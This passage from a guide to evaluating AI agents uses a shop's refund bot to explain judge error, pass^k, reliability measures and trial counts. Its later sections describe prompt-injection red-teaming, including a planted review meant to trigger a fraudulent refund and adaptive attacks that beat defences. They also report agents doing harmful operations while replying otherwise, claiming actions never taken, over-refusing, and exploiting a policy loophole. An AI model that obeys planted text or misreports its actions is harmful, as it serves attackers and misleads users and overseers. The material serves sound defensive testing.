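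Other judges do less well. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used a separate judge for each aspect of an agent's work, and κ ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 on its development set. *iOSWorld* (2026) covered 128 phone-agent transcripts, and its main judge reached a κ of at least 0.64 with each of four human graders. Larger judge models did no better, and GPT-5.4 was much too strict. The studies used different tasks and labels, so their numbers don't show which way of building a judge is best.

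Human disagreement also limits how well a judge can score. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of people agreed only 88.4% of the time on whether a phone agent had succeeded, before they discussed their differences.

Two graders can give different results because they measure different things. Yadav describes the agreement between the judge model and the code checks as modest. The code checks evaluated the end state, while the judge model evaluated the conversation.

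A single agreement figure also doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes their judge flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% as real violations. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. For a release decision, the shop needs to know how often its judge passes good trials and how often it passes bad ones.

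### Correcting for judge error

Suppose the support agent succeeds in 90% of its trials, and the judge passes 95% of the good trials and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 trials, 900 are good, and the judge passes 855 of them. It also passes 20 of the 100 bad ones. The shop therefore sees a success rate of 87.5%.

The general calculation uses four letters:

- *p* is the true success rate.
- *q* is the pass rate that the judge reports.
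- *s* is the share of good trials that the judge passes.
- *f* is the share of bad trials that the judge passes.

The reported passes come from both groups:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms with *p* gives:

q = f + (s − f) × p

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.875 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.90, the true rate.

The original error was only 2.5 points because the judge's two kinds of mistakes partly cancelled out. The same judge would give 57.5% to an agent that succeeds half the time. This judge overrates agents whose true success rate is below 80% and underrates those above it. It also shrinks differences, so a four-point improvement shows up as three points.

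The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to judge models and estimate *s* and *f* from a sample that people have labelled.

The formula works only if the judge passes good trials more often than bad ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If *s* and *f* are equal, it divides by zero. If they are close, the result is unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. With *s* at 60% and *f* at 50%, a one-point change in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

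A judge that passes everything can't be corrected. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the batch of 100 conversations in which the system reported no failures. The shop would have to find the true failure rate another way, such as by having people read a sample.

The formula also gives a negative corrected rate, which is impossible, when the reported rate is lower than *f*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments, and set negative results to zero.

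Small samples are a more common problem. If people label 200 random trials of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, only about 20 will be failures. If the judge passes four of those, the estimate of *f* is 20%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. In the example, that uncertainty alone would put the corrected success rate between about 86% and 91%. Labelling more failures would narrow the range.

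The correction also assumes that *s* and *f* stay the same when the agent changes. But if a new version of the support agent writes more confident closing messages, the judge may pass more of its failures, and the old value of *f* will make the new version look better than it is. The shop should therefore label some new transcripts after any major change to the agent.

### When the test is wrong

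Correcting for judge error doesn't help if the task itself is faulty. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. On their public dashboard, GPT-5.2 (xhigh) scores 51.6% on the original tasks and 67.7% on the clean ones. Some of the difference may be because the faulty tasks were also harder.

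Faulty tasks can also hide differences between agents. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic gives results for τ²-bench's airline tasks before and after it corrected them. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%.

One correction concerned the loophole that Opus 4.5 found in the airline's policy. The policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, but it allowed customers to upgrade their cabin, and customers in a higher cabin could change flights. The model therefore proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flight, although the test's expected answer was a refusal.

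The system card is more cautious about this solution than Anthropic's guide to evaluations is, and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. When Anthropic rewrote the policy to forbid changes by any route, the model stopped using the loophole. A company that finds its agent doing something similar should first decide what its policy is meant to prevent, then fix the policy or the test.

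The best-known case of a misleading score is CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that a less restrictive harness raised the score to 78%, and that fixing grading errors in eight tasks and removing one task that had become impossible raised it to 95%. The harness made about twice as much difference as the grading.

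Some of the grading errors came from how the developers set the tolerance for answers. They had run each task three times by hand and based the tolerance on the variation between runs. When all three runs gave identical results, the grader allowed no variation and rejected tiny rounding differences. The best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, so few got far enough to expose such problems.

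Anthropic says that when a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is usually broken. It also describes tasks from the evaluation organization METR in which the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions lost points.

However, scores would drift upward if reviewers read only the failures, because they would find good trials that the grader rejected but not bad ones that it accepted. An agent may pass by cheating on the check or by luck. In one τ-bench trial that Cao and colleagues examined, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy didn't allow. The agent correctly refused and offered her a new booking, which she accepted. But the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The test treated any change to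 the database as a failure, so the agent passed only because the conversation ended before it could book.

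## Measuring reliability over repeated runs

An agent that gets the kettle refund right in one trial may have been lucky. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, a Qwen model attempted the same expense-reimbursement task three times and scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

Averaging over many tasks removes some but not all of this variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of real software issues. The same agent's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. An improvement of two or three points between versions may therefore be noise.

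### At least one success, or all of them

Two measures summarize repeated trials of a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Pass@k is useful when a developer can ask a coding agent for five fixes, run the tests and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because customer service needs consistency. If an agent gets a refund right in only four of five trials, a customer could still receive the wrong refund.

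Suppose a tester runs a task n times and sees c successes. The estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. The pass^k formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. The pass@k formula gives 1 minus the share that contain only failures.

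If the support agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three trials contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Pass@3 is 100% because only two trials failed, so every group of three includes at least one success.

Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 51% instead. The estimator draws three trials without replacement, so each success drawn leaves one fewer among the remaining trials, which gives 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8. Cubing is equivalent to drawing with replacement, so it can count the same success three times. The 51% would be right if the agent's true success rate were 80%, but the shop only knows that 8 of 10 trials succeeded.

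Squaring an observed success rate can overestimate the chance of two successes in a row. For an agent that succeeds half the time, that chance is 25%. A tester runs the agent twice and squares the observed success rate. A quarter of the time, both trials succeed and the tester gets 100%. Half the time, one succeeds and the tester gets 25%. Otherwise, the result is zero. These results average 37.5%, which is too high. The pass^2 estimator gives 100% when both trials succeed and zero otherwise, so it averages 25%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that when a rate is raised to a power, overestimates of the rate raise the result more than equal underestimates lower it.

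An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in a single test. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the same case of 8 successes in 10 trials, but with k = 8, and gets a pass^8 of 2.2%. With 9 successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with 7 it would have been zero. A useful figure for a single task therefore requires many more than k trials.

### What an average hides

Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so has a 42% chance of passing three in a row. The 42% figure is correct for a single task, or for a set of tasks that are equally hard for the agent.

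But suppose the shop has two tasks. The agent always succeeds at changing a delivery address and succeeds half the time at refunding a broken item, so its average is also 75%. Pass^3 is 100% for the address change and 12.5% for the refund, for an average of 56%. The shop has to calculate pass^3 for each task before averaging, because cubing the 75% average would give 42%.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. If the shop picks one of the two tasks at random and runs it three times, the agent passes all three trials 56% of the time. If three customers each bring one of the two tasks at random, all three get what they need 42% of the time. *AgentWorld* describes its pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but this is true only if all eight ask for the same thing.

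In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, including refunds, bookings and insurance claims, and ran each one 20 times per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of trials and passed all 20 trials on 47.5% of the tasks. Its failures were concentrated in about half of the tasks, because if every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all 20 trials on almost none of them.

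Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, averaged 57.4%, only nine points lower, but passed all 20 trials on just 17.6% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. A shop looking only at the averages would underestimate how much less dependable these two models were.

The separate measures also help explain how a change affects an agent. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B on these tasks before and after further training. Its average success rate rose in all five business areas, but pass@20 barely changed. The training had mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve sometimes. Its observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90, although some of these changes were probably due to chance.

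*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) proposes sorting tasks into those the agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves, and the shop can sort its own tasks the same way. If the agent sometimes solves a task, it has the tools and information it needs. If it never solves a task, it may be missing one of these, or the test may be broken.

### Twelve measures of reliability

A low pass^k can mean that the agent is inconsistent or that it isn't very good. Rabanser and colleagues try to separate reliability from the success rate. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

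| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Outcome | Whether repeated trials of a task end the same way |
| | Mix of actions | Whether trials use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether trials take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay steady |
| **Robustness** | Faults | How much success remains when tools fail |
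| | Environment | How much remains when data formats or field names change |
| | Wording | How much remains when users phrase a request differently |
| **Predictability** | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| **Safety** | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
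| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

For outcome consistency, let p be the share of a task's trials that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that succeeds in all five trials, 0.36 for one that succeeds in four, and 0.04 for one that succeeds in three. It is also 1 for a task that fails all five times, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score.

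Rabanser and colleagues intended this. If the agent always fails at exchanges and always succeeds at refunds, the shop can send exchanges to staff, which it couldn't do if failures were spread at random. Repeated failure occurs in practice. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents failed to solve even one task of a certain type in all three attempts, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. The consistency score is therefore useful only alongside the success rate.

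The score is also too high when there are few trials. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but with five trials per task it would average 0.20.

The measures of action compare every pair of trials. Suppose the support agent finds the customer, reads the order and issues the refund in one trial, then swaps the first two steps in another. The pair scores 1 for the mix of actions, which is identical, but 0.33 for their order, because two of the three positions differ. Both trials may be good, so a low score on these measures isn't necessarily a fault. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving them out where flexibility is useful.

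Each robustness measure is a ratio, with a maximum of 1:

robustness = success rate under changed conditions / normal success rate

If tool failures cut one agent's success rate from 90% to 72% and another's from 10% to 8%, both agents score 0.8.

For predictability, the agent has to say how confident it is after each task. Calibration groups tasks by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate. An agent that claims 90% every time but succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.8. If it claimed 70% every time, its calibration would be perfect, but staff still couldn't tell which refunds to check. Discrimination covers this by taking every possible pair of one success and one failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. The Brier score, which the original formula subtracts from 1 so that higher is better, combines the two:

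Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The safety measures multiply to give a risk:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those tasks)

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to the worst violation in the task. The harm score alone can be misleading because it can fall when an agent improves. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks have violations, nine minor and one severe. The harm score is 0.68. If developers fix the nine minor ones, the harm score drops to zero because only the severe violation remains. The combined safety score rises from 0.97 to 0.99, reflecting the improvement.

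A useless agent can do very well on several of these measures. For example, an agent that answers every request for a valid refund with "Sorry, I can't help" and then reports 0% confidence would have perfect outcome consistency, calibration and Brier scores, and it might never break a rule that limits what agents may do.

Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an overall score from consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They leave safety out because a rare disaster would barely change the average.

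### Two years of models compared

The study applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were the 165 in GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

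The researchers then changed the conditions. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each request with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce. They renamed data fields, changed date formats, and introduced faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. A judge model looked for rule violations.

Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between trials because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents generally chose similar kinds of actions in each trial but took them in different orders.

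Most models handled tool faults well, but the test may have been easier than the 20% fault rate suggests. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the code around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiment worked this way, the agent would have seen faults on only about 2% of all calls.

Rewording caused more trouble. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the customer's phrasing changed, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. An airline agent has only a few tools, which limits the effect of a misunderstanding, while an agent searching the open web can end up on entirely different pages if it misreads the question.

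Newer models were better calibrated, especially Claude models, but all the models were overconfident on τ-bench. Most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying which trials to trust. A shop using these models would therefore gain little by sending low-confidence refunds to staff.

The newest leading models also broke fewer rules. Severe violations were rare, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund, which the shop has to worry about.

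The study used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and just one harness for each. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also acknowledge that their safety results depend on a judge model and that other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. Running the agents at temperature 0 may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings companies use. The study also predates the newest models.

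A more basic objection is that reliability may not need separate measurement if agents keep getting more capable. An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Until agents are perfect, two with the same success rate can differ in ways that matter, because one may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its owner can identify, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

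The gap between average and repeated success in Li and colleagues' results supports this reply. The objection is stronger for a narrow product, though. An agent that handles only simple refunds might succeed close to 100% of the time, so a consistency score would add little. The shop would mainly need to know how rare the remaining failures are.

### How many trials a claim needs

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Rabanser and colleagues point out that general-purpose agents have no fixed set of operating conditions, because people can ask them for almost anything. The shop has an easier job, since it could define failure as a refund of the wrong amount or to the wrong person, and use last month's conversations to decide which requests to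 test.

Suppose it runs 300 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The agent may never fail, but the test can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures in 100,000 conversations. When an agent completes n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate the test can't rule out is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

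| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13,900 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives the bounds for 20 and 50 trials. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates 299 trials for a 1% rate and argues that developers should do this calculation before a test, so they know what they could claim from a clean result.

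When failures are rare, a test without any failures may provide very little information. Suppose the shop's old agent fails once in 1,000 conversations, and the shop hopes the new one fails half as often. It runs 520 trials of the new agent without a failure. The chance of that result is 77% if the agent has improved as hoped, but it is still 59% if the agent hasn't improved.

The more failures a test finds, the more trials it needs to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests agents trained by trial and error in simulations, calculates how many trials are needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%. It takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

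The shop still can't keep adding trials until the result looks good, because stopping at that point makes a false claim more likely than the stated confidence suggests. It should set the number of trials in advance or use a sequential test, which allows for early stopping. *Physical AI* describes one that needed up to 32% fewer trials to compare robots. If developers repair the agent after a failure, they have to start counting again because the repaired agent is a new one.

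An agent that gets the refund right in 98 of 100 trials could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 93%. *AgentAssay* therefore allows "inconclusive" as a verdict alongside pass and fail, for when the range of plausible rates includes the required rate.

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the kettle test 300 times limits the failure rate only for that test, and it reveals nothing about exchanges or lost parcels. Milletarì and Kundu show how much this matters when a team estimates an average success rate. For M tasks with N trials each, the variance of the average is:

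variance = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / N) / M

The variance between tasks measures how much their true success rates differ. The variance within tasks is the average of p(1 − p), where p is each task's true success rate. Increasing N, the number of trials per task, reduces only the within-task part of the average score's variance, while adding tasks reduces both parts.

In their simulated example, running 20 tasks 20 times each gave a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 trials as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, making the result look almost three times as precise as it was. By their formula, spreading the 400 trials over 100 tasks would reduce the standard error to about 3.5 points if the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as in the example. The shop would then have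 only four trials per task, too few to say much about the agent's consistency on any one task.

Even a large test can fail to show which of two good agents is better. Over more than 10,000 trials each, Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% on Li and colleagues' tasks and GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4%. With standard errors of 1.9 and 1.6 points, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks helps because differences in difficulty then affect both versions equally. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one version always solves and the other doesn't. Suppose there are 12 tasks that only the new version of the support agent always solves, and three that only the old version always solves. If the versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the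 improvement is probably real.

Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the judge model passes one in five failed trials, 300 trials without a reported failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.2% instead of 1%.

Testing for some failures doesn't require thousands of trials. For example, a scripted test is enough to check the $100 refund limit. The shop still needs repeated trials for mistakes that no simple rule can block, such as refunding the wrong kettle. Pan and colleagues also advise retesting whatever a later change could affect.

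## Testing for harm and attacking the agent on purpose

The shop's support agent could do harm in three ways. It could make a mistake on its own, such as refunding the wrong kettle. It could give a customer something it should refuse, such as another customer's address. Or it could follow instructions that a third party left in text it reads while helping an honest customer. The shop has to test for each separately, because an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

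### Mistakes, harmful requests and planted instructions

Ordinary tasks reveal the agent's own mistakes, as long as graders check for broken rules as well as wrong results. AI developers run such tests on a large scale. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's review, reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many high-severity warnings as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in such tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

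In a test of harmful requests, the simulated customer is the adversary and might claim to be Dana without knowing her postcode, then ask the agent to send Dana's next order to a new address. The agent should refuse, and the database should stay the same. The shop also needs a harmless version of this test, in which the real Dana passes the identity check and asks for the same change. Otherwise an agent could pass by refusing every change of address, a fault known as excessive refusal.

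AI developers measure both how models handle harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's other recent models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol without refusing more harmless ones.

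Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, to make the agent serve the attacker. It works because a language model receives the shop's policy, the customer's messages and the results of tool calls all as text, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection, an older attack that slips commands into a database query (reported in Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, 2026).

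An agent that resists attacks typed directly into the chat may still be vulnerable to attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, direct attacks rarely worked, but indirect ones worked more often.

### A planted product review

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how someone could use it to cause harm. Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for reading product reviews, so that it can check whether other buyers report the same defect. Anyone with an account can post a review, so reviews are a likely place for an attack. In a test copy of the shop, a tester posts a review of the $64 kettle. Part of it is an ordinary complaint, and the rest tries to get the agent to refund order 1150, a blender that the attacker bought and wants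 to keep. The blender cost $90, so the $100 limit won't stop the refund.

Dana doesn't know about the planted text. She reports her cracked kettle, and the agent verifies her identity, reads order 1182 and looks up the reviews. The harness adds the reviews, including the planted text, to the model's next input, which also contains the shop's policy and Dana's messages. The agent then either ignores the planted text or acts on it, and the refunds in the final database show which it did.

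| Refunds in the final database | Dana's task | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| **$64 on order 1182** | Done | Not met |
| **$64 on order 1182 and $90 on order 1150** | Done, with a harmful side effect | Met |
| **$90 on order 1150** | Not done | Met |
| **None** | Not done | Not met |

The last row is hard to interpret because the agent may have stopped in response to the planted text or failed for an unrelated reason. The tester should also run the conversation with a harmless review in the same place.

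A run also proves nothing if the agent never opens the reviews. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *AgentDojo*, a test environment that later studies still use. They recorded the tool calls that each task requires and planted the attack text in the data those calls would return. They graded the runs with code instead of a judge model, because text that hijacks the agent could hijack the judge too.

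Something similar may already have happened to a real shop. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* covers a report by Rein Security about an unnamed retailer's assistant that read outside websites to compare products. The researchers started their attack with this feature. They also found that the app's search field had weaker filters than its chat window. Rein is a security company with an interest in the problem, and nobody can check its report against an unnamed retailer. Still, the report gives shops a reason to list every route by which outside text reaches their agents and to test each one.

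### Three measures of an attacked agent

AgentDojo combined 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger, to produce 629 attacked cases. Debenedetti and colleagues defined three measures:

- **Success without attack** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything. They call it benign utility.
- **Success under attack** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no side effect that serves the attacker. They call it utility under attack.
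- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that refuses everything scores 0% on all three measures. That is a perfect score on the third, so the other two are needed to detect such an agent.

Weak agents can also seem more secure than they are. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest that less capable ones often failed at the attacker's task even after the planted text had hijacked them. Cautious agents can seem secure for a different reason. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but in the transcripts it often put off financial actions when the request left out details. To test its resistance properly, the researchers first had to tell it that it had enough information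 to act.

Defences can lower the attack success rate by making the agent less useful. *CT0* (2026) used 32 AgentDojo tasks and two fixed attacks on each. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when nobody attacked it, and 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded. One guard model cut the successful attacks to 4, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With another, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A fixed filter that looked for known patterns stopped every attack, but the agent completed its task in only 18 of the 64 attacked runs, compared with 42 without the filter.

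A low success rate under attack is a problem for the shop even if no money goes missing. If the agent stops work whenever a review looks suspicious, anyone who can post a review can block refunds for that kettle.

Testers can't measure resistance to attacks by counting refusals, because an attack can fail without the model refusing. In *INFUSE* (2026), most attacks failed, but no model refused in more than 1.0% of attacked runs. A judge model counted 19.6% of the runs as compromised, while simpler automatic checks counted 15.4%, so the choice of grader alone can change the measured attack success rate by several percentage points.

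### When the reply and the computer disagree

In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent's reply and its actions disagree when it is given a harmful instruction. They ran OpenClaw, an agent that works directly on its owner's computer, with six models on a real operating system. The basic set has 117 instructions, such as sending a login token to an unknown mailbox, and each model attempted each one three times.

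One judge model saw only the instruction and the agent's final reply, and decided whether the agent had claimed to have carried it out. A separate agent ran commands to inspect the computer before and after the conversation, and a second judge used the results to decide whether the operation had happened. Another agent then restored the computer for the next test.

| Model | Carried out the operation | Carried it out without confirming it | Claimed it without doing it |
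|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 71.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 69.8% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | 58.1% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 57.0% | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| **Qwen3.6-Plus** | 55.8% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 40.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

The first column includes the second. The researchers describe the second column as agents that refused in words while doing the damage. However, they count a reply as compliance only if it confirms that the job is complete, so an agent that agreed, acted and never confirmed would be counted in that column too.

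Grading errors also make the last two columns uncertain. When people checked 351 cases, they disagreed with the judge of replies in 4.0% and with the judge of the computer in 2.0%. Together these errors could affect up to 6% of cases, while replies and actions differed in only 8% to 10%. The first column is more reliable because it depends mainly on inspecting the computer.

In these 117 tests the user gives the instruction openly, so the first column doesn't show how often an outsider could take over the agent. Some of the instructions could be legitimate. For example, a computer's owner might have good reason to stop the service that allows remote logins.

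Another 702 tests disguised the same instructions in six ways, and the results depended heavily on the model. In Hermes Agent, a second product also tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 46.7% of the plain instructions. False claims that the work was an authorized test or a debugging session cut this to less than 2%, while misleading text in a file that the agent loads as guidance raised it to about 64%. With DeepSeek V3.2, every disguise, including the false claims, raised the rate. If the shop tried only the false claims on a Claude-based agent, it would wrongly conclude that the agent was nearly immune to harmful instructions.

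The harness also affects how many of the instructions an agent carries out. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out 58.1% in OpenClaw and 34.5% in Hermes Agent, while Qwen3.6-Plus carried out 55.8% in OpenClaw and 76.1% in Hermes Agent.

The researchers also tried a simple defence in OpenClaw. The agent had to state each action's concrete effect before taking it, and refuse if the effect was harmful. This cut the rate from 71.5% to 18.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 40.6% to 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models stopped carrying out any of the instructions to send data outside. The results cover only harmful instructions, so they don't show whether the defence also stopped the agent from sending legitimate messages.

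### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The shop can save a set of planted reviews and rerun it after every change, which makes a good regression test. But a real attacker can rewrite a review that fails.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Some defences target prompt injection, and others target users who try to get forbidden content from a model. Most had originally let through almost no attacks. The researchers' automated attackers repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next ones. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

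One of the defences marks trusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the outside content. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model specially trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the people together succeeded in all of them.

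These attackers had plenty of computing power, and when attacking a filter they could also see the filter's estimate of how likely a text was to be an attack. Someone posting a review might lack these advantages. The results show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but not how much computing power or information that requires.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that needs fewer resources and sees only whether each attack worked. A language model reviews the best attempts so far, identifies possible reasons others failed and writes a new attack, repeating this for only six rounds. The PIGuard filter blocked every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks got through. With another filter, the success rate rose from 12.6% for fixed attacks to 33.4% for adapted ones.

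Fixed attacks can also make a defence look better than it is when the model already resists them. They succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence added to it would have looked excellent.

Defences that restrict what the agent may do worked better than filters that look for suspicious text. Ma and colleagues tested a restriction that accepts a sensitive detail, such as a payment recipient, only if it traces back to the user. When there was no attack, this lowered the agent's success rate by at most 7 percentage points, while the filter PIGuard cut it by between a quarter and a half.

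Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more of the task open. Without a defence, fixed attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 87.5% when the user told the agent to do whatever some outside text asked, such as the items on an online to-do list. The shop should therefore test both "Refund my kettle" and requests like "Please do what the manufacturer's recall page says," which makes an instruction on that page look like part of the job.

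A large number of attacks doesn't guarantee a thorough test. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks with known weaknesses. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other. The same pattern appeared in three of four setups, though each was small. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so counting techniques would be more informative.

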